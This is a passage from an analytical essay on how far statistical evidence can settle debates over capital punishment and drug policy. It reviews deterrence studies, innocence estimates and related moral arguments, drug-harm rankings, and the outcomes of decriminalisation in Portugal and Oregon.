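By the early 2000s economists had data on many places over many years, which seemed to promise a better answer. In the best-known study, *Does Capital Punishment Have a Deterrent Effect?* (2003), Dezhbakhsh, Rubin and Shepherd used county data from 1977 to 1996. Their preferred model estimated that each execution saved about eighteen lives, after subtracting the prisoner's. Subtracting the prisoner's life assumes that a murderer's life counts for exactly as much as a victim's, which Ruth would accept but Daniel would not.

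A simple comparison of executions with murders could mislead in several ways. A wave of murders may lead a state to execute more people, and politicians who press for executions may also lengthen prison sentences. Dezhbakhsh and colleagues tried to avoid these problems with instrumental variables. This method requires something, such as a lottery, that changes how often a state executes people but has no other effect on murder. The researcher uses only the changes in executions that the lottery explains. In place of a lottery, the study used police payrolls, spending on courts, prison admissions and the Republican share of the presidential vote.

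It is hard to believe that police payrolls affect murder only through arrests, death sentences and executions. Donohue and Wolfers obtained the data, reproduced the published results exactly, and then made small changes to the preferred model. The table shows the results, with a minus sign where executions appeared to increase deaths.

| Version of the preferred model | Net lives saved per execution |
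|---|---|
| As published | 18 |
| One variable for the Republican vote instead of six | −18 |
| Without Texas | −42 |
| Without California | −29 |
| Only police, court and prison figures as instruments | −52 |
| Only the Republican vote as an instrument | 289 |

The second row came about by accident. The article described a single variable for the Republican vote at the most recent presidential election, but the computer code contained six, one for each election, so that the vote could have a different effect each time. Donohue and Wolfers argue that nobody has a good reason to prefer one row to another, and they do not claim that any row gives the true effect. Depending on the row, the estimates imply that executions either save lives or lead to more deaths.

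Donohue and Wolfers also applied the method to states without the death penalty, where it should have found no effect because there were no executions. Five of the study's six models still produced estimates of between 71 and 164 lives saved per execution. In another test, they paired each county's data with the murder rate of another county chosen at random, and repeated this a thousand times. The scrambled data produced an estimate at least as large as the published one 30 per cent of the time. After they allowed for the tendency of counties in one state, and successive years in one county, to resemble each other, the margin of error ran from 82 lives lost per execution to 119 saved.

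Several other studies of the period also reported deterrence, and two of the three researchers treated this agreement as strong evidence. Joanna Shepherd told Congress that the studies were unanimous. Paul Rubin told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2006 that only one study questioned the results, and Donohue and Wolfers later pointed out that it was theirs. But agreement among published studies is weaker evidence if researchers or journals tend to discard results that are not statistically significant. Across six studies, Donohue and Wolfers found that less precise estimates tended to be larger, with a correlation of 0.88. Imprecise estimates should fall both above and below the true effect, so this pattern suggests that many small or negative results went unreported.

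All these difficulties stem from the rarity of executions. In 2003 the United States had 16,503 homicides and 65 executions. If each execution prevented 1.2 murders, the minimum that would change Ruth's vote, the total would be 78 murders, or less than half of one per cent of that year's homicides. The murder rate often changes by much more than that in a year for other reasons. Researchers might therefore detect an effect of eighteen lives per execution, but they are very unlikely to be able to distinguish an effect of 1.2 from no effect.

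### The National Research Council's two verdicts

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on scientific questions, has reviewed this literature twice. Its 1978 review focused chiefly on Ehrlich's work and found that the existing studies provided no useful evidence on whether executions deter murder. The council also doubted that statistical analysis could ever settle the question for the death penalty as Americans practised it. After three more decades of research, the council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) concluded that the studies were still "not informative" about whether capital punishment decreases, increases or has no effect on homicide. Its committee recommended against using them to decide policy.

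One of the committee's three main reasons was that none of the studies took account of how severely states punished the murderers they did not execute. Even the states that execute the most people send most convicted murderers to prison, and a state that executes more people may also impose longer prison terms. A fall in murders there might be due to the prison terms rather than the executions.

The studies also lacked a believable account of what potential murderers know about the risk of execution. Only 15 per cent of the people sentenced to death since 1976 had been executed, and courts had overturned many of the other sentences, so even an expert would struggle to calculate that risk. Researchers measured it in several ways, got different answers, and had no good reason to choose one over another. Other studies looked for changes in murder rates just after an execution, or when executions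 rose above their trend, but didn't show that potential murderers follow the trend.

Nobody can observe how many murders Texas would have had with a different set of punishments. Researchers therefore rely on assumptions, for instance that states adopt the death penalty more or less at random, or that it affects murder equally everywhere. Their conclusions are only as credible as those assumptions.

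A Texas study shows how much can depend on such choices. According to an abstract collected by the Criminal Justice Legal Foundation, one model estimates about 2.5 fewer homicides after an execution. A second model, which allows for some murders being postponed by a month or more rather than prevented, estimates a reduction of about 0.5 over a year. Ruth would keep the death penalty if the first figure were right but abolish it if the second were.

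A study can fail to detect an effect that exists, so the committee explicitly rejected reading its verdict as a finding that the death penalty does not deter. A bathroom scale, for example, may not move when someone puts a letter on it, even though the letter has weight. The committee also did not say that other punishments fail to deter, since it did not review the much larger literature on prison.

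People on both sides have overstated what the studies show. Shepherd and Rubin did so in their testimony. The Death Penalty Information Center, an American organisation that compiles research on the subject, reports the committee's conclusion accurately in a 2026 summary, but under a heading stating that studies "consistently debunk" deterrence. Davis Vanguard's *Death Penalty Ineffective in Reducing Homicide Rates, Study Finds* (2026), a news report on the Center's work, repeats the error in its title.

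Donohue and Wolfers went a little further than the committee. They were unsure whether executions raise or lower the murder rate but confident that the effect is not large, because a large one would have shown up across fifty states and nearly seventy years. The committee's objections weaken this inference, since differences in prison sentences could conceal a large effect. But those differences would have to cancel the effect almost exactly, in many places and over a long time. That seems unlikely, so it is reasonable to doubt that an execution saves eighteen lives while remaining unsure whether it saves two.

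### Studies since 2012

Some later studies examined states that stopped executing people. Oliphant (2022), in *Estimating the effect of death penalty moratoriums on homicide rates*, studied Illinois, New Jersey, Washington and Pennsylvania. For each state, he used the synthetic control method, which weights other states so that their average homicide rate closely tracks that state's before the moratorium, then uses the average to estimate what would have happened without the moratorium. Homicide fell slightly relative to the estimate in all four states, but by too little to rule out chance. Heflin (2023), in *The Impact of Execution Moratoriums on Homicide Rates*, applied the same method to four states with moratoriums and also found no significant effect.

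These studies avoid some of the arbitrary modelling of the earlier work, and they are evidence against the fear that murder will surge when executions stop. But the four states in Oliphant's study had executed very few people in the preceding decades. New Jersey had executed nobody since 1963, so a potential murderer there would hardly have noticed the change. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, Oliphant warns that the results may not hold in other states. We can infer little from them about what would happen if Texas stopped executing people.

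Cruder comparisons still appear. The Death Penalty Policy Project's *DP3 Study* reports that the public and the police are safer in states without the death penalty. That may well be true, but the difference alone cannot show the penalty's effect, since a state may keep the death penalty because it has many murders.

It would be just as easy to misread the most recent figures as evidence that executions deter homicide. *Executions Spiked in 2025, but the Death Penalty Is Still Losing Ground* (Stubbs, 2026) reports that executions in the United States rose in 2025 to their highest level in years. *What's Driving the Homicide Decline?* (Roberts, 2026) reports that homicide had its largest one-year fall on record that same year, and by 2026 the homicide rate was at its lowest since at least 1900. National trends of the kind Ehrlich used would now seem to favour the death penalty again, but homicide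 had been falling since 2022, well before executions surged. In September 2026, four dozen crime scholars met to assess nearly fifty possible causes of the decline. The only one that a majority rated as major, at 57 per cent, was the easing of disruption from the pandemic. If specialists cannot agree on why homicide fell so much, there is little hope of detecting any effect of a few dozen executions, in either direction.

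The Death Penalty Information Center's 2026 summary still relies mainly on the 2012 review, so the position has changed little. Large effects in either direction look unlikely, and researchers cannot distinguish small effects from zero with the available evidence.

### How many people sentenced to death are innocent?

Wrongful death sentences are also hard to count, because most are never discovered. Samuel Gross and three colleagues published the best estimate in 2014. American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death between 1973 and 2004, and 117 of them, or 1.6 per cent, had been exonerated by the end of that period. Gross and his colleagues thought the true share of wrongful sentences was much higher. Lawyers and courts look hardest for mistakes while a prisoner faces execution, but courts reduce many death sentences to life in prison, and few people keep investigating those cases afterwards.

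Gross and his colleagues therefore borrowed survival analysis from medicine. Doctors use it to estimate how many patients would die of a disease within a given time when some patients leave a study early. The researchers counted exonerations instead of deaths, and treated prisoners who left death row for any other reason, including execution, like patients who leave a study early. They estimated that if everyone sentenced to death had remained under threat of execution for 21 years, 4.1 per cent would have been exonerated, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 5.2 per cent.

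That is an estimate of exonerations, and using it to estimate innocence introduces two possible errors. Some innocent prisoners will not be able to prove their innocence even in 21 years, and some exonerated prisoners may be guilty. The researchers judged the first error to be larger and called their figure conservative. The method also assumes that prisoners who leave death row early are about as likely to be innocent as those who stay. They could be more likely to be innocent if courts reduce sentences because of doubts about guilt, or less likely if governors let executions proceed because they have no such doubts.

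Research on exonerations for all crimes supports the view that many errors stay hidden. *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse* explains that American appeals are generally limited to procedural mistakes and rarely exonerate anyone, so exoneration usually requires compelling new evidence. Witnesses had lied or made false accusations in 64.7 per cent of the American exonerations tabulated in *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions*, and officials had committed misconduct in 61.6 per cent. People who lie or commit misconduct have good reason to conceal it.

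In 2006 Justice Antonin Scalia endorsed a much lower error rate, 0.027 per cent, which has also had some influence. It came from dividing an estimate of wrongful convictions by the number of all felony convictions. But the known exonerations were nearly all for murder and rape, while the felony total included millions of burglaries and drug offences that hardly anyone reinvestigates. Because of this mismatch, the rate is almost useless for estimating how many death sentences are wrongful.

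Ruth and Daniel took 4 per cent to be the share of innocent people among those *executed*, but Gross and his colleagues' estimate of 4.1 per cent was for those *sentenced to death*. The share among the executed is probably lower, because people with the strongest claims of innocence tend to get off death row alive. The researchers did not try to estimate that share, though they thought it almost certain that several of the people executed since 1977 were innocent. If the true share were 1 per cent, Ruth's threshold would fall only a little, from 1.2 to 1.05 murders prevented per execution.

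### Unequal application and cost

The most famous study of unequal application of the death penalty covered more than two thousand Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. After adjusting for 39 other factors, David Baldus and his colleagues found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white as when the victim was black. Warren McCleskey, a black man sentenced to death for killing a white police officer, relied on the study before the Supreme Court in 1987. The Court upheld his sentence by five votes to four. The majority assumed that the study was statistically valid but ruled that McCleskey had not shown that anyone deliberately discriminated against him in his own case.

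The justices in *McCleskey* were divided over a legal question, but unequal treatment also raises a similar moral question. Ernest van den Haag, a social theorist who defended the death penalty, held that guilt is personal, so a murderer who deserves to die still deserves it when other murderers escape. His opponents reply that a state should not impose its gravest punishment at all if race affects who receives it. Better statistics would not resolve this disagreement, or settle whether to remedy the inequality by executing fewer killers of white people or more killers of black people.

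Cost is more straightforward. In 2008 the Urban Institute estimated that a Maryland case ending in a death sentence cost the public about $3 million, compared with $1.1 million for an eligible case in which prosecutors did not seek death. Costs vary by state, but they matter for deterrence as well as budgets, because a state might prevent more murders by spending the same money on police. Someone who thinks justice requires execution may still consider the extra $1.9 million well spent, and someone who opposes executions on principle would oppose them even if they cost nothing.

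### What would remain

Even if all these numbers were known, Daniel, Ruth and Miriam would still have much to disagree about, most clearly retribution. Immanuel Kant imagined an island society that decides to disband, and insisted that it must first execute the last murderer in its prison. The execution could not deter anyone, because there would be no society left to protect. Kant thought that the murderer deserved it and that the people would share in the guilt if they failed to carry it out, so no study of deterrence could count against his view.

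People who value human dignity disagree about whether it forbids or supports capital punishment. Justice William Brennan wrote in 1972 that "even the vilest criminal remains a human being possessed of common human dignity", and concluded that the state may not treat anyone as an object to discard. Kant supported execution, also out of respect for the offender. He thought that executing a murderer treats him as a responsible person who chose his act, whereas punishing him to influence others merely uses him.

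People also disagree about how bad it is to execute an innocent person. Neither an innocent prisoner nor a murder victim deserves to die, which is a reason to count the two deaths equally. But the state kills the prisoner deliberately, after promising a fair trial, and in the name of every citizen. Anyone who thinks this makes the prisoner's death worse still has to decide whether executing one innocent person is worse than failing to prevent several murders. Scholars have debated that comparison sharply in recent decades.

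### Could deterrence make execution obligatory?

In "Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?" (2005), the law professors Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued that the death penalty might be obligatory if each execution really did save eighteen lives. We usually judge killing more harshly than letting people die, but they doubted that this distinction makes sense for a government. A government always has some policy on murder, they argued, and if it chooses prison when execution would save more people, it has chosen a policy under which more people die. In their view, officials cannot excuse that choice by saying that private criminals did the killing.

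Sunstein and Vermeule answered other objections in the same way. Execution is irreversible, and it sometimes falls on the innocent or on members of disadvantaged groups, but the same is true of murder. If executions prevent many murders, these considerations may favour the death penalty. They also addressed the argument to deontologists, who believe that some acts are wrong even when they have good results. Many deontologists allow exceptions when enough lives are at stake, and Sunstein and Vermeule thought that saving eighteen lives per execution might be enough.

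Their factual premise has not held up well. They presented the argument as conditional, but they also called the new studies "powerful" and "impressive", as Donohue and Wolfers note. In 2008 Sunstein and Wolfers wrote a newspaper article concluding that the evidence did not establish a deterrent effect. This does not affect the conditional claim, which stipulates the facts and is therefore a good test of what moral disagreement would remain if they were settled.

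Carol Steiker, a law professor at Harvard, replied in "No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required". She accepted that governments have special duties to protect people, but denied that failing to deter a murder is morally equivalent to an execution, because the state kills on purpose only when it executes someone. Execution may also be unjust *as punishment*, if no crime justifies it or if the state imposes it unfairly, whereas an undeterred murder is not a punishment. She added that Sunstein and Vermeule's reasoning would commit them to other brutal or disproportionate punishments if these deterred crime.

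Steiker's argument about governments seems stronger. Sunstein and Vermeule are right that a state is responsible for deaths it could have prevented, but it does not follow that it is responsible for them in the same way as for deaths it inflicts. A city that refuses to lower its speed limit bears some responsibility for the resulting deaths, but few people would equate the refusal with having the police shoot the same number of motorists.

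Her point about brutal punishments is even harder to answer. Even if torturing a convicted murderer saved eighteen lives, most people would think it wrong, and Sunstein and Vermeule could agree only by saying that justice forbids some punishments whatever their benefits. But Ruth, Daniel and Miriam disagree about whether execution is one of those punishments.

Steiker has not shown, though, that deterrence could never justify an execution. A person might agree that purposeful killing is much worse than failing to prevent a murder, perhaps ten times worse, and still accept an execution that saves eighteen people. Miriam rejects execution however many lives it would save, but that position requires an absolute prohibition, which Steiker's distinctions alone do not establish. They give us reason to require that an execution save many lives, but we still have to decide how many.

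### Who has to prove what?

The evidence on deterrence is too weak for legislators to judge whether executions prevent enough murders to meet a modest threshold, but they have to vote anyway. Van den Haag proposed treating the decision as a bet. If a state executes murderers and this does not deter others, some murderers have died for no benefit. If it spares them and executions would have deterred others, innocent people will die. He preferred to risk the lives of the guilty rather than the lives of the innocent.

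The bet does not account for the innocent people who will be executed, or for the possibility that executions cause murders as well as prevent them. The philosopher David Conway also objected that van den Haag was trading the prisoner's certain death for the mere possibility of saving someone. This does not show that the bet is always bad, since people reasonably accept a sure loss to avoid a possible disaster. Whether it is worth taking depends on how likely each outcome is and how much is at stake.

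For example, Ruth might think there is one chance in ten that an execution prevents five murders, and that otherwise it has no effect. That averages half a murder prevented per execution, which is well below her threshold of 1.2, so she should oppose the death penalty. Someone with the same beliefs who gave a guilty murderer's life only a tenth of the weight of a victim's would have a threshold of 0.3 and should support it. If a person thinks an execution is just as likely to cause a murder as to prevent one, the two possibilities cancel out, and the person's position depends only on their values. Ruth would then vote against the death penalty and Daniel would vote for it.

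Any estimate of the odds that the death penalty deters murder needs a basis. The National Research Council's committee said that people may still form a judgment about deterrence, so long as they do not claim to base it on the existing studies of capital punishment and homicide. The Death Penalty Information Center cites a survey in which 88 per cent of leading criminologists did not believe that the death penalty deters murder. Their opinion deserves some weight if they were drawing on wider knowledge of how offenders behave, but very little if they were only repeating the studies that the committee rejected.

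Many people would rather not act on uncertain evidence when a life is at stake. They may say that a state must prove that an execution will do good before it kills anyone, much as a criminal court must acquit a defendant who is probably guilty if there is reasonable doubt. A supporter of the death penalty can instead ask for proof that abolition is safe before the state removes something that may protect future victims. Others would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to change the law. Under that rule, Texas would keep the death penalty and Michigan would continue without it, given the same inconclusive evidence.

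Experiments can't show which of these rules is right, because the choice depends on which mistake is worse and who should bear the risk of it. In *Gregg*, Justice Potter Stewart acknowledged that there was no convincing evidence either way about deterrence, but then wrote that for many potential murderers "the death penalty undoubtedly is a significant deterrent". He could have upheld the law without that claim by saying that judges should leave the decision to elected legislatures when the facts are unknown. Oliphant asks policymakers to consider the evidence on deterrence in light of the "gravity and finality" of execution, which suggests a heavier burden of proof for those who want executions. That position is reasonable, but Daniel could reject it without disputing any of Oliphant's data.

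## What can evidence settle about drug policy?

Researchers have much more data for studying a change in drug law than for studying the death penalty. Executions are too rare for anyone to tell whether each one prevents one or two murders, whereas drug deaths are common. Oregon alone had 977 accidental overdose deaths in the last eleven months of 2021. Researchers can also use figures on arrests and treatment. But most arguments about drugs are about harm, and nobody can total the harm a drug does without deciding what counts as harm and how much each kind matters.

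### Nutt's ranking

The psychiatrist David Nutt chaired the British government's advisory council on drugs until 2009, when the Home Secretary dismissed him over his public statements about how harmful various drugs were. Nutt then founded an independent committee of experts, which met for a day to score the harms of twenty drugs. *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) reported the results.

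The panel scored drugs on sixteen criteria. Nine covered harm to the people who take a drug, including fatal overdose, slower deaths from diseases such as lung cancer, dependence, and the loss of a job or a home. The other seven covered harm to other people, including injuries, crime, family breakdown and economic cost. On each criterion the panel gave 100 points to the most harmful drug and scored the others in proportion, so a drug half as harmful as the worst got 50.

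These points cannot simply be added up. The drug that does the most environmental damage and the drug that kills the most people each get 100 on that criterion, though the first may do much less harm. The panel therefore compared how much the step from 0 to 100 mattered on each criterion and weighted the criteria accordingly. It decided, for instance, that fatal overdose should count 80 per cent as much as slower deaths. Nutt and his colleagues then multiplied the scores by the weights and added the results, which gave alcohol a total of 72, heroin 55, crack cocaine 54, tobacco 26 and cannabis 20.

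The scores are estimates of fact, if rough ones, while the weights are judgments of value. Suppose an invented drug A often kills its users but rarely leads them to hurt anyone else, and an invented drug B does the reverse. If *u* is a drug's score for harm to users, *o* its score for harm to others, and *w* the share of the weight that goes to users, its total is

*w·u* + (1 − *w*)·*o*

| Drug | Harm to users | Harm to others | Total if *w* = 0.4 | Total if *w* = 0.7 |
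|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 44 | 62 |
| B | 40 | 70 | 58 | 49 |

B has the higher total harm in the first column and A in the second, although neither drug has changed. Their totals are equal when *w* is about 0.56. A toxicologist might show that A should score 60 rather than 80, but can't show that users should get 70 per cent of the weight.

In the British ranking, harm to users had a weight, *w*, of 0.46. Alcohol came first mainly because of the harm drinkers do to other people, though the panel judged heroin, crack and methamphetamine more harmful to their users. Based on the published scores, crack would have overtaken alcohol if *w* had been about 0.7. Someone who thinks the law should ignore the harm that adults do to themselves would set *w* at 0, which would increase alcohol's lead over heroin from 17 points to about 46.

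Changing the weights cannot reverse every comparison, because a drug that scores lower than another on every criterion will have the lower total under any weights. In Broman et al. (2025), seventeen American experts repeated the exercise for nineteen drugs and ranked fentanyl most harmful, with 90 points, and psilocybin mushrooms least harmful, with 3. When they gave harm to users no weight, fentanyl stayed first and the bottom five drugs kept their places. Anyone who thinks mushrooms are more harmful than fentanyl will have to dispute the scores.

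### The critics and Nutt's reply

Three American drug-policy researchers, Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson, thought the whole enterprise was misguided. In *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness* (2011), they first pointed to a technical mistake. The British panel seemed to have scored harm to users per person but harm to others for the whole country. Tobacco and GHB, a sedative, therefore both scored 37 for harm to users, although Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and only about 50,000 people who took GHB. Tobacco's total score was only a third higher than GHB's.

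Lawrence Phillips, the decision analyst who worked with Nutt and later ran the American panel, told its members that earlier panels had considered both the harm to each user and the number of users. His account is hard to reconcile with the equal scores for tobacco and GHB, so the critics' reading seems better. The American panel did try to count both factors.

Their second objection was that the weights express the panel's own values. Scientists know more than voters about liver disease, but that does not entitle them to decide how bad a case of liver disease is compared with a burglary. The panel also counted only harms, so its method left out the pleasure people get from drugs. Caulkins and colleagues point out that alcohol is legal partly because people value its pleasures, while lawmakers likewise ignore the benefits that users see in other drugs.

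The most damaging objection to harm scores is that they don't measure how much harm would change if a drug's legal status changed, which is what legislators need to know when choosing between policies. If we could eliminate all the harms of one drug, Nutt's ranking would be a good reason to choose alcohol. It gives much less reason to ban alcohol, because a ban would not eliminate those harms and would bring new ones, such as gang violence. Some of the harms included in the ranking, such as crime and the cost of prisons, depend on the law as well as the drug itself.

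This problem is acute in the American ranking because its panel added a criterion for legal consequences, which covers criminal records, imprisonment and stigma. A drug can score as more harmful because the police arrest people for using it. Broman et al. use their results to argue against punishment, and they are entitled to count it as a harm. But a legislator who assumes the total measures only the drug's own effects will be misled.

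Broman et al. also found that their scores correlated at −0.26 (a perfect match would be 1) with the legal classification of drugs in the United States. They conclude that the law is out of line with expert knowledge. But the law classifies drugs by their potential for abuse, accepted medical uses and risk of dependence, and it leaves out alcohol and tobacco. The low correlation shows that the law does not rank drugs by total harm, but a defender of the law could answer that it was never meant to rank them that way.

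Caulkins and colleagues proposed a table instead of a single score. It would have a column for each type of harm and at least two rows for each drug, one under the present law and one under the proposed change. Legislators would see, for example, that heroin kills many people by overdose but does little damage to the organs, while tobacco badly damages the organs but kills few people by overdose. They would then decide for themselves how much weight to give each harm.

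Medical Xpress' *Revisiting the David Nutt debate* (2011) summarises the exchange that followed in the journal *Addiction*. Nutt conceded that the ranking "ain't perfect" but thought it was still useful, since governments already reduce every drug to a single point on a scale when they classify it. Two Canadian researchers, Benedikt Fischer and Perry Kendall, added that governments were ignoring the evidence altogether, so even a flawed ranking would be a great improvement. Caulkins and colleagues answered that if the public finds several dimensions hard to understand, experts should help.

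Nutt's reply is fair but incomplete. A government that puts cannabis in one class and heroin in another has already weighed their harms, usually without publishing its weights. But his reply doesn't explain why a committee of scientists should choose the weights. Broman et al. concede that "data cannot provide weights" and recommend asking the public, politicians, police and drug users for theirs.

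Different groups may well give different answers. *Differences between users' and addiction medicine experts' harm and benefit assessments* compares the views of German drug users and doctors. Both groups rated alcohol as more harmful than cannabis or mushrooms. Where they differed, the researchers attributed an "attraction bias" to the addicted users and a "treatment bias" to the doctors. Each group may be biased about the facts. Doctors, for example, mostly see users whom drugs have harmed. But if the groups disagree about how much a drug's pleasures are worth, we can't call that a bias without knowing how much those pleasures are really worth.

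### Portugal after 2001

One way to compare drug policies is to look at a country that changed its own. In 2001, Portugal decriminalised all drugs, meaning that it stopped treating possession of small amounts as a crime, while selling drugs remained illegal. According to *Non-medical cannabis use*, the police may still stop someone who has up to about ten days' supply, which for cannabis is 25 grams, but they then send that person to a "dissuasion commission" within 72 hours. The commission assesses the person's situation and can impose measures such as a ban on practising certain professions.

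In the 1990s, an estimated 0.5 to 1 per cent of Portugal's population used heroin, and rates of HIV and hepatitis were extremely high among those who injected drugs, according to Vieira and Faria's *Portugal and It's Drugs Policy* (2022). After the law changed, deaths among drug users fell considerably, especially in the first few years, and more people entered treatment, according to European monitoring data cited in *2.5 g, I could do that before noon*. According to the same source, drug use in Portugal has stayed below the European average, but that shows little about the law unless we know how Portugal compared beforehand.

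These results are encouraging, but decriminalisation was one of thirteen strategies Portugal adopted in 1999. The country also planned to double public spending on prevention and treatment over five years and to expand services that make drug use less dangerous, such as needle exchanges. No one can tell from the national figures how many lives the change in the law saved and how many these services saved. The law also changed later. *20 years of Portuguese drug policy* reports that in 2008 the Supreme Court made it a crime again to possess more than ten days' supply for personal use, and that courts punished users more often in the following decade, sometimes with jail.

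Portugal offers good evidence that a country can decriminalise drugs without disaster if it also pays for treatment, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a place changes the law and pays for little else.

### Oregon's Measure 110

In November 2020, 58 per cent of Oregon voters approved Measure 110, which from 1 February 2021 replaced criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of any drug with a fine of up to $100, waived for anyone who completed a health assessment. The measure was also meant to provide about $300 million every two years for treatment and related services, but the state had paid out only $40 million by June 2022. Overdose deaths rose steeply, and researchers disagreed about whether the measure caused the increase.

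Spencer (2022), in *Does decriminalization cause more drug overdose deaths?*, used the synthetic control method, as Oliphant did for moratoriums on executions. He used a weighted average of other states to estimate how many accidental overdose deaths Oregon would have had if it had not decriminalised drugs in February 2021. The estimate for February to December 2021 was 796 deaths, but Oregon had 977, which is 181 (23 per cent) more. Spencer repeated the calculation for every other state except Washington, as though each had decriminalised drugs that February, and none of them departed from its estimate as sharply as Oregon did.

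Joshi, Rivera and colleagues used the same method in *One-Year Association of Drug Possession Law Change With Fatal Drug Overdose* and found no association. They counted every type of overdose death, including suicides, and followed Oregon until March 2022. They also ran the calculation for 49 other places, and 12 showed a departure as large as Oregon's, so chance could easily have produced Oregon's result.

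The two estimates are fairly close, although newspapers reported them as opposite findings. Joshi and colleagues estimated 0.268 extra deaths a month per 100,000 people, which is 11 deaths a month in a state of about 4.2 million. Spencer's figure works out to 16. The researchers disagree mainly about how easily this many extra deaths could arise by chance, and neither Spencer nor Joshi's team could be confident with barely a year of data.

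Both also left out fentanyl almost entirely. This synthetic opioid is far more potent than heroin, and it spread across the United States from east to west over several years. *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon* (Zoorob, Park and colleagues, 2024) dated its arrival in each state by the share of police-seized drug samples that contained it. That share jumped in New England in 2014 and in Oregon in the first half of 2021, just as Measure 110 took effect.

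Without adjusting for fentanyl, Zoorob and colleagues found 1.83 more deaths per 100,000 people in each half-year than expected. When they accounted for the fentanyl share, they found 0.51 fewer deaths per 100,000 than expected, with a margin of error equivalent to between 289 fewer and 117 more deaths over two years. After they added the fentanyl share to Spencer's analysis, the increase he had found was no longer statistically significant.

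That would settle the matter if the law had not affected the fentanyl share. But decriminalisation might have attracted fentanyl dealers, in which case adjusting for fentanyl would hide some of the deaths the law caused. Zoorob and colleagues reply that fentanyl surged at about the same time in all four neighbouring states, so it would probably have reached Oregon anyway.

Hall, Hansen and Matsuzawa (2026), in *Did Drug Decriminalization Increase Overdoses*, raise the subtler problem that a change in policing can itself change the fentanyl share of the samples police send to laboratories. Suppose the police send 100 samples, 20 of them fentanyl. They then stop arresting people for possession and send only 50 samples, but 20 are still fentanyl. The fentanyl share has doubled from 20 to 40 per cent without any more fentanyl on the street. If something like this happened in Oregon, the fentanyl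 share partly measures the change in policing, and adjusting for that share removes part of the effect researchers are trying to measure.

Hall and colleagues estimate from data through 2023 that there were about 1,186 excess deaths in Oregon and 1,895 in Washington, which also relaxed its law in 2021. The increase remained with other measures of fentanyl. In City Journal's *No, Seriously, Decriminalizing Drugs Kills People*, Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute adds that the researchers found no equivalent rise in California, Nevada or Idaho. If fentanyl alone had caused the deaths, one would expect a similar rise in those states.

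Lehman thinks this "should lay to rest the debate". Aaron Brown disputed that in Reason's *No, a new study does not 'lay to rest' the debate* (2026), and accused Lehman of misstating the paper. Washington gives good reason for doubt. Its highest court struck down the possession law in February 2021, but the legislature had recriminalised possession as a misdemeanour by that summer. The estimate is right only if this milder law caused nearly as many deaths per person as full decriminalisation did in Oregon. That is possible, because arrests fell sharply in both states, but we would also see similar increases if something else had raised deaths across the Pacific Northwest.

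Another group of researchers looked for the month when the trend in each state's death rate changed. Webster reports in *On Oregon's "Failed Experiment"* that they found Oregon's rate was flat until December 2019, fourteen months before Measure 110 took effect, and then rose by 3 per cent a month. This makes it hard to blame the measure for starting the surge, though it could still have made the rise steeper. The date also fits poorly with the fentanyl explanation, because Zoorob and colleagues date fentanyl's main spread in Oregon to more than a year later.

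The case that Measure 110 caused deaths is stronger than it was in 2024, and nobody has produced good evidence that it saved lives in its first three years. The number of deaths it caused, if any, is still uncertain by hundreds a year. All of this evidence concerns decriminalisation with very little new treatment, so it doesn't contradict the evidence from Portugal.

### After the return to criminal penalties

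Oregon's legislature made drug possession a crime again from 1 September 2024, with up to six months in jail. Counties may offer "deflection", which lets people avoid a charge if they enter a treatment programme. Jefferson Public Radio's *One year in, Oregon's efforts to curb drug use* (2025) reports 9,893 arrests for possession in roughly the first year, though most also involved another crime. Of the 1,727 people who qualified for deflection, 1,308 entered a programme, and about 48 per cent failed to complete it.

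Overdose deaths in Oregon have fallen since the new law, but the law may not be the reason. Midgette and Reuter (2026) point out in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* that deaths across the whole country began to fall in mid-2023, more than a year before Oregon restored its penalties. In Washington, deaths rose faster after the state made possession a crime again, which is also evidence against a simple link between penalties and fewer deaths.

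Better data would help, but Oregon has not collected them. Right Now Oregon (2025) reports that state auditors could not tell whether services funded under Measure 110 had reduced deaths or improved access to treatment. According to Willamette Week (2026), police in Multnomah County, which includes Portland, made 1,570 arrests for possession between September 2024 and June 2026, while few people used the county's deflection centre.

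### Which outcome should count?

Oregon's criminal justice commission estimated that Measure 110 would spare about 3,700 people a year a conviction for possession. Suppose Nadia, a voter, would accept one additional death for every fifty people spared a conviction. She should support decriminalisation if it causes fewer than 74 extra deaths a year (3,700 ÷ 50). On Hall and colleagues' estimate, it caused about 400, so she should oppose it. On Zoorob and colleagues' estimate, even the top of the range is about 58, so she should support it.

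Nadia's vote depends on which researchers are right, as does the vote of anyone whose threshold is between 58 and 400. In the argument about executions, only Ruth's view depended on which researchers were right about deterrence. Evidence can probably change more minds about drug policy than about executions, because both sides of the drug debate usually argue from consequences. Reformers promised that Measure 110 would save lives, and its opponents said it was killing people. One commenter on Lehman's article had always supported decriminalisation on the ground that "I own my own body", but was having second thoughts because it seemed to be going badly.

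However, the calculation includes only two outcomes, and it is only as neutral as that list. Corey Davis, who worked on the study by Joshi and colleagues, says in a statement from NYU Langone that fewer arrests and no increase in deaths "signal reduced harm", so he counts an arrest as a harm. Spencer quotes the head of an Oregon recovery charity, who regarded arrest as a flawed but real "pathway to recovery". Part of this disagreement is factual, since researchers could find out how many of the people arrested recover. The rest is about values, because some people think an arrest is bad even when it helps the person arrested, and others think lawbreakers deserve to be arrested even when it doesn't help them.

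Campaigners emphasise different outcomes. The Drug Policy Alliance (2024) opposed restoring penalties, arguing that arrests would fall most heavily on communities of colour. Lehman stresses open-air drug markets and disorder in Portland as well as deaths. OPB (2023) quotes a campaigner for restoring penalties who cited the study that found more deaths but said her point held "regardless of either study". By then 63 per cent of Oregon voters wanted the penalties back, and many of them may have cared more about what they saw on the street than about mortality statistics.

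Researchers have studied deaths most closely because every state records them in the same way every month. No one keeps comparable records of how frightened people feel on their way to work, or of how much enjoyment drug users get. An evidence-based debate therefore tends to favour those who care most about preventing deaths over those who care most about public order or personal freedom, even if every study is flawless.

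### Harm to oneself

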